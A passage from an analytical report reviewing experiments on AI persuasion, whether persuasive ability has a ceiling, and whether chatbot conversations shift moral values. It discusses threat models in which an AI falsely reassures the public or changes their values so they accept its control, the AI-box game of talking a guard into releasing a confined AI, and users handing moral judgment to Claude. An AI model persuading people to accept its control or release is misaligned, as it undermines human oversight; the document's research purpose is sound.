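One conversation a year would therefore have little lasting effect on opinions. But many people talk to chatbots every week, and if each conversation renewed the effect of the last, opinions could stay shifted for as long as the conversations continued. Nobody knows whether this happens. The effects might accumulate, or people might get used to the arguments and stop responding.

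### What a shift of ten points means

A ten-point shift on the scale would move someone from 45, slightly against a policy, to 55, slightly in favour. Someone who started at 20 would move to 30 and still be against it. The ten points are also an average, so it could be that everyone moved by ten points, or that one person in five moved by fifty and the rest didn't move at all.

The effect on a population depends on how many people are near the middle. Suppose that opinions on a policy follow a bell curve with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 25, so that 42% of people are above 50 and support it. If everyone moves up by ten points, support rises to 58% and the policy gains a majority. But suppose instead that half the population is at 15 and the other half at 85. The same shift then changes nobody's side. (These populations are invented.)

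The rise in support also depends on how many people talk to the AI. In the first population, if only one person in twenty did, support would rise by about 0.8 percentage points instead of 16. That could decide a very close referendum. If the effect then faded as much as it did in the ten-month follow-up, the gain would shrink to about 0.1 points.

So to change public opinion through conversation, an AI system would need to reach a large part of the public and keep reaching it. A widely used assistant already has that reach, unlike a campaign that has to find each voter and start a conversation.

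### What the experiments leave out

The participants had agreed to take part and were paid, so they gave the AI attention it might not get elsewhere. Waldron quotes Rand's warning that chatbots can only persuade people who engage with them, which Rand thinks is hard to get people to do. Political campaigns reportedly now use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but the experiments can't show how many of those voters would keep talking for 14 minutes.

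In these studies, there was also nobody arguing for the other side. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that real politics is full of competing messages, and that people can ignore sources they don't like. If both sides had equally good AI, much of the persuasive effect might cancel out.

Opponents could also attack the chatbot's reputation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade people of views that academic economists share, and was less successful when they thought it was politically biased. But a competing message only helps if people hear it, and someone who asks one trusted assistant about everything may not hear the other side.

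In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) accept that randomised experiments are good at establishing causes, but argue that ratings taken just before and after a conversation are too narrow a measure of persuasion. Persuasion can also mean a lasting change in what people believe, how they behave or where they look for information. The ratings also don't show how people interpreted the chatbot, for example whether they thought it had access to all human knowledge or repeated a company's official line.

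Wardle and colleagues cite transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiment in which the people most invested in a theory often resisted, and some dismissed the chatbot as naive. One said it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that belief still fell on average, even among people with deeply entrenched views, but an average can combine large changes in some people with none in others. If the people who care most about human control are also the hardest to persuade, the average would overstate how easily an AI could weaken organised resistance.

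All these experiments measure opinions, beliefs about facts, or small actions. None shows that a conversation changed what someone cares about, a question covered in "Whether conversation changes values as well as opinions". If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, conversation seems better suited to falsely reassuring people than to changing their values. To get people to accept its control, an AI could give them a long list of reasons to think it was safe, and the evidence on accuracy suggests that many people would not notice which reasons were false.

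## Whether persuasive ability has a ceiling

An AI system that beats champion debaters may still be unable to change anyone's views by much. A computer can play noughts and crosses perfectly, but a careful ten-year-old will draw with it every time, because the game leaves no room to play better. Persuasion might be like that, or it might be more like chess, where computers kept improving long after they had beaten the world champion.

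### Three claims about AI persuasion

People who argue about "superpersuasion" often have different claims in mind. One is superhuman persuasion, which means only that AI could persuade people better than the best humans can. A bolder claim, called deep persuasion here, is that AI could move most people a long way on things they care about, such as their religion or who should govern them. The most extreme is unlimited persuasion, the ability to make anyone believe anything.

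Unlimited, superhuman and deep persuasion are easy to confuse. One stubborn person is enough to refute unlimited persuasion, and AI's lead over champion debaters supports superhuman persuasion, but neither is evidence about deep persuasion.

The argument about changing human values depends on something close to deep persuasion. An AI would have to cause a large, lasting change in enough people, on something they care about. The persuasion doesn't have to be superhuman, because a system no better than a good salesman might manage it by talking to everyone every day for years. It also doesn't have to work on everyone, since a minority of holdouts might be too few to restore human control. Less persuasion would be enough if an AI only had to win over a few powerful people or falsely reassure the public.

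### Why people may be hard to persuade

The best-known case for a low ceiling comes from Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who wrote *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). In a 2024 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he argued that animals keep sending signals only if this benefits the senders, and keep paying attention to them only if this benefits the receivers. If most messages had harmed the people who believed them, humans would have evolved to stop listening.

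For example, some gazelles jump on the spot when they see wild dogs. A sick or injured gazelle can't do this, so the dogs can trust the display. A foetus has no similarly reliable way to show how much food it needs. It produces large amounts of hormones to get more from its mother, but her body produces hormones to resist, so she ends up giving about the same amount as before.

Mercier therefore thinks our ancestors were probably as wary as chimpanzees, which usually ignore a human who points to where something is. He rejects the idea of an arms race in which people started out gullible and slowly learned suspicion. In his view, people could safely trust each other more only as they got better at checking what they heard. He calls these checks open vigilance, a new name for an idea he set out with Sperber, Clément and colleagues in *Epistemic Vigilance*. People compare a claim with what they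 already believe, judge the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well.

If wariness came first, people who feel overwhelmed should fall back on disbelief. Mercier thinks this is already happening. People hear so many claims from strangers they can't question that they mostly ignore the ones they disagree with. Those who distrust vaccines have heard accurate information about them and rejected it. People might treat a flood of arguments for control by AI the same way.

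Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier, objected that evolution also gave people good instincts about food, and then food scientists invented nacho-cheese Doritos. Mercier replied that even overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%, which isn't bad given the temptation. But a small daily error can add up to a large change in weight, and small errors in belief could add up too.

A related view is that AI may have few persuasive techniques left to discover, because evolution has already found most of them. Persuading others has always brought allies and status, so humans have had a long time to get good at it and at resisting it. But running was also useful to our ancestors, and cars are still faster than any human. A large part of AI's advantage seems to be that it writes faster than any human could have evolved to.

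Mercier said he didn't know much about language models, and the largest experiments came later. Their results fit part of his account, because he thinks good arguments can change minds dramatically, and AI seems to persuade mainly by supplying information. But they cast doubt on how well people check that information. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and just as strongly with people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

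Other evidence is more favourable to human judgment. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, who were good at spotting false news and tended to be too sceptical of true news. The difference may arise because readers can often compare a headline with other things they know, while few people can check the cost of a rail scheme during a chat.

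Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that people are less gullible than is commonly thought, but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Even if most people are wary, enough can still be fooled to keep fraud profitable.

### What bigger models add

If persuasion had no ceiling, one might expect larger AI models to be much more persuasive than smaller ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested this with single messages in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. They had 24 models write 720 short arguments about American policy and measured the effects on 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points.

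Across the whole range of model sizes, each tenfold increase added about 2.9 points. But models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did about as well as the largest ones, which probably had more than 300 billion.

Larger models seem to have done better mainly because they were more competent. The researchers scored each message on whether it was readable, kept to the topic and argued for the right side. Once they took this score into account, size no longer made a significant difference. Emotional and moral language didn't reliably predict persuasiveness either. The largest models already had perfect scores, so they had nothing more to gain in this way. (Competence might not be the true cause, since the researchers could only observe it and did not assign it at random.)

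The researchers estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for such messages, though they thought it might be higher for models trained to persuade. According to Bocconi University, where one of them works, the published version of the study suggests that another tenfold increase in model size might add less than one point.

The 12-point ceiling applied to only one format. Conversations with AI have since moved opinions by about 13 points. However, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cautions that researchers can't directly compare persuasion scores from systems that differ in how interactive they are.

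In conversation too, size poorly predicts which of the leading models will be most persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study of 707 issues, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger, moved them by 10.5 and 9.1.

The 13 points in 2026 are not much more than GPT-4o's 11.8, even though most of the models were newer. The 2026 models also had the advantage of all using the information-based approach that had worked best in 2025, and of arguing for policies that the debaters had picked as the easiest to defend. This hints at a plateau, but the two studies used different participants and policies.

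### Small effects in real campaigns

Simon and Altay argue that mass persuasion is difficult whatever the technology. Spending on the 2024 US elections exceeded $15 billion. Yet an analysis of 40 earlier field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Nine further experiments found the same. One campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

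Commercial advertising isn't much stronger. Increasing the advertising budget by 1% typically raises sales by about 0.1%.

Simon and Altay think the main obstacle to persuasion is getting people's attention, because voters already receive more messages than they can take in. Repetition doesn't reliably help. Repeating false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely.

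However, adverts are a poor model for AI assistants, because people choose to talk to an assistant. General elections are also unusually hard to influence, because both sides campaign and most voters already support a party. An AI system that encouraged people to rely on it might have no organised opponent. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with AI can significantly change opinions, but doubt, as Rand does, that people would engage the same way outside experiments.

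They also point out that changing people's incentives often works better than persuading them. Raising the price of cigarettes, for example, reduces smoking more than urging people to quit does. An AI company could probably win more acceptance by making its product hard to give up than by arguing for it.

Simon and Altay expect societies to adapt to new tricks as well. People have always been able to lie, and they keep communication useful by remembering and punishing liars. A news outlet that used AI to mislead its readers could lose them for good if a competitor exposed it. The effect of adverts on sales declined between 1940 and 2004, which gives this view some support. Consumers may have become more resistant, though more competition between adverts could also explain the decline.

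But a society can adapt only if someone notices the trick. People may not notice if they can't tell which claims are false. Labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive so far. Adapting also takes time, and it won't help if it comes after the point of no return.

### Why the right facts can be hard to find

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, gives a mathematical reason why persuasion takes so much effort. A speaker has a list of true facts and wants a listener to think that some claim *E* has a probability of at least *p*. The speaker chooses which facts to mention. The listener updates correctly on those facts, but doesn't consider what the speaker might have left out. The problem is to decide whether there is a selection of facts *R* for which

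P(*E* | *R*) ≥ *p*

1. Checking one selection is quick. The speaker rules out every possibility that conflicts with the chosen facts, then works out how much of the remaining probability falls on *E*.

2. Trying every selection is slow. With *N* facts there are 2<sup>*N*</sup> selections, which is about a million for 20 facts and more than a billion billion for 60.

3. The speaker can't simply judge the facts one at a time, because each can change what the others mean. It looks bad for a suspect that she was outside the shop at midnight. It looks innocent if she lives above the shop, and bad again if she moved out last month.

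4. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that a method that always solved it quickly could also quickly solve a large family of notoriously difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

Wojtowicz's proof of the last step turns a puzzle called exact cover into a persuasion problem, but it contains a gap. It wrongly assumes that if no member belongs to all the groups, then no two groups overlap. In the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, no member belongs to all three, but every two groups share a member.

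The theorem is still true, and a related problem, set cover, gives another way to prove it. Suppose a lawyer wants to rule out every rival to a client's story. Each fact the lawyer mentions rules out some rivals, but also one version of the client's own story. Because a little doubt always remains, mentioning too many facts weakens the case. The lawyer needs a small set of facts that together rule out every rival. Deciding whether such a set exists is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

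Wojtowicz compares persuasion to mathematical proof, where finding a proof is harder than checking it. This may explain why an argument can change people's minds even when all the facts are public. They could have put the argument together themselves, but it would have taken too long.

The result doesn't put a ceiling on AI persuasion. It concerns the hardest cases, and Wojtowicz accepts that others are easy, such as picking the favourable results from a long series of measurements. Real listeners also don't update their beliefs perfectly, and a persuader rarely needs the best possible selection of evidence, just as delivery companies find good routes even though route planning is NP-hard.

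The result suggests that better persuasion may require more and more computing power. This could favour AI over its audience, because listeners also face a difficult search when they try to work out which missing facts would change their view.

### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Some humans seem capable of deep persuasion. Cult leaders get followers to give up their savings and families, and a few preachers and politicians have changed what millions of people live for. Sceptics reply that these figures were in the right place at the right time and attracted people who were already looking for something. People also remember a guru's converts, even if he failed to persuade almost everyone else.

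Short conversations show little sign of such rare talent. In the 2026 experiments, the standard deviation among persuaders of the same kind was only about 0.7 points. Yet the AI beat the best human by 4 points, so the range of human ability was a poor guide to the limit of persuasive ability.

An AI system might also combine the strengths of many persuaders. Suppose ten people can each win over a different tenth of the population. A system that could imitate all ten, and knew which one to imitate for each listener, would win over everyone. But if all ten appeal to the same tenth, the system would win over no more people than any one of them.

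There is little evidence so far that personalising arguments makes them much more persuasive, since it added very little in the 2025 study. But those systems had only a person's opinion, their reasons for it and a few details such as age and political party. An assistant with access to five years of someone's messages would have far more information, and could wait for the right moment to raise a subject.

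An AI could also learn from experience much faster than a human. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 56,000 conversations to train the model that picked the most persuasive replies, and they think a less restricted version would work better. A large AI company has far more conversations than that, but it would need a way to tell whose convictions had changed. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 experiments, does not allow the researchers to share most of their transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

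People's preferences are often inconsistent, and a persuader can exploit that too. Someone might believe both that ordinary people should make the important decisions and that decisions should be left to whoever knows most. An AI that kept bringing up expertise and never mentioned self-government could move this person a long way toward the second view without contradicting anything they believed. But a rival could move them back just as easily, so this kind of persuasion may not last.

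### Altman's forecast

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, which might lead to very strange outcomes.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of any overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, but many of the studies it pooled had used older models or simpler formats. In the 2026 experiments, AI was more persuasive than every group of experts it was tested against.

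Those models were not superhuman in general, so Altman was right that superhuman persuasion would come first, at least in written conversations between strangers. How much earlier it came depends on when AI becomes superhuman in general.

His forecast doesn't look as good if he meant deep persuasion, because most of the AI's effect faded within a year and many of the people who changed sides may not have cared much about the policy. The "strange outcomes" are too vague to score.

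### Informal trials

A few people have tried to test stronger forms of persuasion on themselves. In 2025 a writer for Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, opened a market on whether users could persuade the writer to settle it as "yes", and promised to try very hard to settle it as "no".

Over the following weeks, users threatened to leave bad ratings, offered cat pictures and sent long daily messages. One met the writer in person. The writer settled the market as "yes" after users pledged about $4,000 to charity, though the writer estimated that they might have given half of that anyway. Afterwards, the writer thought the chance of giving in had been about 20%.

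The trial was meant as a human benchmark for AI, but it is a weak one. It had only one participant, who decided what counted as being persuaded and may have wanted an interesting story. Little was at stake besides play money. The donations worked partly as a bribe, and people can take a bribe without changing their opinion. Another user announced a similar market but warned that they would be much harder to persuade, which suggests that the result depends heavily on who takes part.

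The writer concluded that persuasion works like a thermostat, because every push for "yes" provoked a push for "no". A critic replied that with peer pressure, one push often leads to more in the same direction, as when one person at a party urges a friend to drink and others join in.

Another kind of trial is the AI-box game, in which one player acts as a confined AI and tries to talk a guard into releasing it. Such games can show that a person determined to refuse may give in, but not how often, because people are more likely to write about a guard's surprising defeat than a routine refusal.

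These trials do include something that the large experiments leave out, which is a person who has decided beforehand not to give in.

### How to detect a plateau

Persuasive ability can have diminishing returns without having a ceiling. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points, each gain takes ten times as much computing power as the last, but progress never stops. There is a ceiling only if the gains keep shrinking. Suppose that today's models move opinions by 12 points and the next tenfold increase adds 1.6. The table shows what would happen if later gains stayed at 1.6 points, and if each were half the one before.

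| Computing power | Equal gains (points) | Halving gains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 10 times | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 100 times | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 times | 16.8 | 14.8 |

If the gains keep halving, the effect would never exceed 15.2 points. But the two patterns are identical at first and only 0.8 points apart at 100 times today's computing power. If people's final ratings typically differ by about 15 points from what their first ratings would predict, researchers would need roughly 5,500 people per model to detect that difference. At 1,000 times today's computing power, they would need only about 900.

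Researchers would also have to keep the issues, conversation length and type of participant the same from year to year. They should retest an old model each time, because people may become more or less receptive to AI. If the old model's effect fell from 12 points to 9 while the effect of each year's newest model stayed at 12, the models would still be improving but people would have become harder to persuade.

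Results also depend on how persuasion is measured and what instructions the models are given. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Grok 4 was the weakest model on a graded scale of agreement but beat GPT-4.1 on a yes-or-no measure. Telling models to use information helped some more than others. An apparent plateau might therefore only mean that nobody has found the right instructions for newer models or tried training them to persuade.

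The rating scale limits how much persuasion a study can measure, since someone who starts at 95 can rise by only five points. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who started fairly opposed to a policy and 3.7 among those who started fairly supportive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have had less room to move up the scale. Researchers looking for a plateau should therefore compare people who started with the same rating.

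Even if the persuasive effect of single conversations clearly plateaued, that wouldn't show that persuasion over months had the same limit. To test for a longer-term limit, researchers could randomly assign people to have one, five or twenty conversations and measure their views several months after the last one. If twenty conversations had no more effect than five, that would be good evidence of a ceiling for repeated contact.

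The most relevant test of deep persuasion would use commitments that matter to people, such as membership of a union or a church. Researchers could pay participants to keep their original position and see how much money it took to cancel out the AI's effect. They would need to take great care, since the experiment might lead someone to lose their faith.

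## Whether conversation changes values as well as opinions

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure people's views on policies, politicians or facts. Two experiments from 2026 came closer to measuring values. In one, a chatbot tried to change how wrong people thought certain acts were. In the other, people discussed a dilemma with a chatbot that took no side, then filled in a questionnaire about what matters to them.

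### Arguing about right and wrong

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment each deserved. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him. After rating an act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts again.

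For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating by discussing the act, without disclosing that aim. If the rating was above 5, it brought up excuses, such as the pressure someone was under. If the rating was below 5, it brought up things that made the act look worse, such as harm that couldn't be undone. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four acts, the controls, a different chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

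The table shows average ratings for the 26 people who came back and whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47, the ratings in the lenient direction went from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81.

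Psychologists often report a change as Cohen's *d*, the change divided by a standard deviation, and usually call 0.8 large. Immediately after the conversations, *d* was 0.74 for leniency and 1.58 for strictness. Two weeks later it was 1.04 and 2.27 (the abstract gives 2.07 for the second figure). The two-week changes were about 0.5 and 1.5 points on a nine-point scale. They look bigger as effect sizes partly because sorting the acts by their first rating leaves little variation within each row. Dividing by the larger standard deviation of the control ratings gives about 0.4 and 1.1.

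The paper also describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings two weeks later were not significantly different from those right after the conversation.

### Ratings that would have moved anyway

People's ratings of the same act vary from day to day. Someone who would usually give the manager a 6 might say 7 one day and 5 the next. If researchers pick out acts that people rated 7, the next ratings will tend to be lower even if nobody has argued about them, and acts with low first ratings will tend to rise. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Teng and colleagues' chatbot always argued high ratings down and low ratings up, so the ratings would have moved in the direction it argued even without the conversation.

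The control ratings in the table don't rule this out. They hardly moved, but they mix acts that started high with acts that started low, so falls and rises could have cancelled out.

The study's overall persuasion score has the same weakness. It measures each change as a fraction of the first rating. For the acts the chatbot argued about, a change in the chatbot's direction counts as positive. For the control acts, a rise counts as positive and a fall as negative. Suppose nobody is persuaded, but a 7 drifts to 6 and a 4 drifts to 5. If the chatbot had argued for both changes, the score for the acts it argued about would be the average of 1/7 and 1/4, or about 0.20. The score for control acts with the same drift would be the average of −1/7 and 1/4, or about 0.05. The real scores after two weeks were 0.16 and 0.03.

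In a supplement, the researchers address this by splitting the control acts into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Straight after the conversations, only the ratings the chatbot had argued about had changed. They differed significantly from the matching controls, although only just for leniency (*p* = 0.045). The immediate effect therefore looks real. People can probably remember a rating they gave five minutes earlier, so their ratings had little chance to drift.

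The two-week effect is much less certain. By then, ratings of the control acts that started high had also fallen significantly, although nobody had argued for leniency, while ratings of the acts the chatbot had argued about stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues interpret this as lasting persuasion, but the control ratings may simply have been catching up. Comparing the full change from first rating to last with the change in the matching controls would help settle this, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

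### Judgments about one act

Even if the new ratings lasted, the participants' values may not have changed. A five-minute conversation about the manager could change how someone pictures the event. They might imagine, for example, that the relative was about to lose her home, and so judge the manager less harshly while caring about fairness as much as before.

The same people also became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. Someone who had come to care less about fairness should judge both the manager and a judge who hears a friend's case less harshly. The follow-up used only the original eight acts, so it can't show whether the conversations affected how people judged anything else. The researchers had chosen acts that people in a pilot study rated as moderately immoral, to leave room for judgments to move in both directions. Firm convictions, such as that torture is wrong,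 might be harder to shift.

The ratings of punishment partly test whether the effect spread, and the results were weak. The overall score shifted modestly straight after the conversations, but the shift had disappeared two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the punishment people wanted rose from 3.23 to 3.94 and then 4.25, and only the last figure was significantly higher than the first. Arguing for leniency had no significant effect. Teng and colleagues point out that they had instructed the chatbot to change ratings of immorality, not punishment. But a person whose values had changed would probably want to treat wrongdoers differently too.

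Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, so the researchers conclude that people didn't notice the influence. This is an indirect test, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for one side and still like it.

### How the Schwartz questionnaire works

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly, with a questionnaire based on Schwartz's circle. It contains 57 short portraits of people to whom something is important, and respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The portraits cover 19 values, which fall into four groups:

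- openness to change, such as freedom and new experiences (*O*)
- self-enhancement, meaning power and achievement (*E*)
- conservation, such as security and tradition (*C*)
- self-transcendence, such as concern for other people and for nature (*T*)

The first two groups concern a person's own interests and the other two concern relations with others. The researchers combined them into a single score for personal focus:

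(4*O* + 3*E*)/7 − (5*C* + 5*T*)/10

Each letter stands for the person's average rating of that group of values, and each weight is the number of portraits in the group. A score of zero means that personal and social values matter equally to the person. Someone who averages 4.5 for *O*, 4.0 for *E*, 4.2 for *C* and 5.0 for *T* has a score of 4.29 − 4.60 = −0.31, slightly on the social side. If their average rating of power and achievement (*E*) rose by a full point, their score would be 0.11, slightly on the personal side.

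The score measures priorities rather than enthusiasm. Someone who rates everything one point higher than another person gets the same score, because the extra point cancels out.

### A chatbot that took no side

Rahman and colleagues asked 200 American adults to write advice about three real dilemmas. In one, someone has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner is happy. In another, a 23-year-old who looks after a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease two hours away. After each dilemma, participants answered a different third of the questionnaire.

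Only the second dilemma involved AI. Three groups of 50 discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people reason, without recommending anything or advocating any values. A control group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations instead.

All four groups began on the social side, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, the three chatbot groups moved to the personal side, shifting 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the control group (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). This was mainly because self-enhancement rose by more than half a point. People did not report caring much less about others.

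By the end of the next dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences from the control group had almost disappeared. They ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. With 50 people per group, though, a small remaining effect could have gone undetected.

One unexpected difference appeared only at that stage. People who had talked to a chatbot now varied less in how strongly they ranked some values above others, while the control group varied more. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot users had come to agree on which values mattered most.

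It isn't clear which part of the conversation caused the shift. The chatbot groups spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group, so some of the effect may come from extra thinking. The control text also only restated considerations already in the dilemma, whereas a chatbot could add new ones. The researchers suspect the cause is the Western, individualistic outlook that other studies have found in commercial models' answers. That would explain why all three models moved people in the same direction, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

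This shift also doesn't support the argument about AI control, because someone who cares more about their own power and achievement might be less willing to hand decisions to a machine.

### Why one effect faded and the other may not have

The two studies differ in too many ways to show that deliberate persuasion lasts and incidental influence fades, though their results seem to suggest it. Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts again two weeks later, so a participant who remembered a good excuse for the manager could reuse it. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and asked about their general priorities, so nothing from the earlier conversation was directly relevant.

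Rahman and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing a person's lasting hierarchy of values, which changes over years, from the values that are active while they make a particular decision. A conversation about a job offer, for example, brings ambition to mind until the subject changes. On this account, the chatbot changed what people were thinking about rather than what they cared about. That can still matter if they decide before the effect wears off, as people who ask a chatbot for advice often do.

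Deliberate attempts to change values can have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which tasks such as analysing one's reasons for holding a value had small to medium effects. None of these experiments used a chatbot like the one Rahman and colleagues used. One 30-minute exercise, meant to strengthen people's concern for others, still had a detectable effect four weeks later. A chatbot could easily lead someone through such an exercise and repeat it. The best way to connect the two studies would be to have a chatbot argue for a value such as obedience or freedom, then give people the full Schwartz questionnaire several weeks later.

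### Writing with a biased assistant

People may also absorb a view by writing it down. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an AI assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The posts written with this assistant leaned towards that side, and so did the writers' answers to a survey afterwards.

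A larger study by some of the same researchers tested more than 2,500 participants in two experiments, on subjects including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. That is roughly 12 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as the shift after the AI conversations about British policies. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer about possible mistakes made little difference.

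*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how such suggestions might work. The writers it describes accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Someone who cares about both justice and mercy could honestly agree with every suggestion in favour of mercy and end up with an essay that never mentions justice. The study wasn't designed to establish causes, so this remains a hypothesis.

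Each of these studies measured attitudes to a particular issue. But if the explanation is right, an assistant could change which values a person applies to a question without arguing against any of their values. Rahman and colleagues' result might have a similar cause, since even a chatbot that recommends nothing has to mention something first.

### Moral advice in real conversations

Participants in experiments discuss whatever the researchers choose. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude shows how often people bring moral questions to a chatbot themselves. One of the risks they measured was "value judgment distortion potential", meaning that a user hands moral judgments over to the AI, which creates an opening for its values to replace their own. Anthropic reports these rates:

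| Level | Example of what the user does | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks it to decide what is right or wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Says they trust only its ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |

A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe ones a day at this rate. The figures are rough because an AI model assigned the levels. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a mild case rated as moderate would still count as within one level.

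Users typically asked whether they had been wrong in a quarrel or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave firm verdicts, calling people "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely objected. Many of these verdicts are partly factual claims, so a user could accept one without changing their values. The conversations also tended not to escalate, so users seem to have been asking for repeated verdicts on one situation rather than gradually giving up their moral judgment.

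Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments received more approval than average, while those with signs that the distortion had happened received less. The second finding is hard to interpret because the researchers often identified such cases by expressions of regret, and someone who regrets a conversation is unlikely to rate it well.

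The first finding matters more for how chatbots develop, since companies train them partly on what people approve of. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, on 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment. Choosing the answers it scored highest had little effect on whether Claude did so. So this training doesn't seem to push Claude towards making people's moral decisions for them, but it doesn't discourage this either.

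In the rated conversations, moderate and severe risks of all kinds became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether this was because Claude's behaviour had changed, different people were leaving ratings, or users had become more willing to discuss personal problems.

### Influence over months

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, and the longest follow-up in the two experiments was two weeks after a single session. An assistant would be more likely to change someone's values through hundreds of conversations over months or years. Rahman and colleagues call for studies of repeated use, to see whether such shifts recur, weaken as people get used to the chatbot, or accumulate.

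There is some evidence that repeated exposure to a biased AI can shift people's judgments within one session. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. They changed their answer in about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed, and their own judgments became more biased over 300 trials. However, judging faces is very different from deciding what matters in life.

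Whether small shifts in values would add up depends on how they fade. Suppose that a weekly conversation moves someone's personal-focus score by 0.4 points, and that a fraction *r* of any shift remains a week later. The total can never exceed 0.4/(1 − *r*). If a fifth remains, the limit is 0.5 points, hardly more than the effect of one conversation. If four-fifths remains, the limit is 2 points, which would change most people's priorities considerably. But if each conversation left a permanent trace of just 0.02 points, the total would pass 1 point within a year. An experiment with 50 people per group has no hope of detecting a trace that small after one conversation, so the near-zero result from Rahman and colleagues can't rule this out. (Apart from the 0.4, these numbers are invented.)

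Only a long trial could settle whether conversation changes values as well as opinions. Researchers could randomly assign people assistants that emphasise different values, and have participants complete the full Schwartz questionnaire before the trial, at its end and several months later. The values most relevant to AI control are probably freedom, obedience and power. Month-long trials of AI companions (see "Emotional attachment to AI and taking its side") show that people will take part in similar studies.

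Researchers would also need to ask participants at the start which changes in themselves they would welcome. Without that record, a trial might show that an assistant had changed people's values, but not whether it had corrupted them.

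## Emotional attachment to AI and taking its side

People who grow fond of an AI system could stop wanting to restrict AI systems, even if they never hear an argument against restrictions. Someone might talk to the same chatbot every evening for two years and come to feel that it understands them. If they then thought of it as a person, switching it off would seem like harming a friend.

In the simple model from "Changed values and false reassurance as two routes to acquiescence", attachment mainly gives people more to lose by resisting, without changing their values or their view of the danger. Even their loyalty to the chatbot would come from loyalty to friends, a value they already held and now extend to an AI system.

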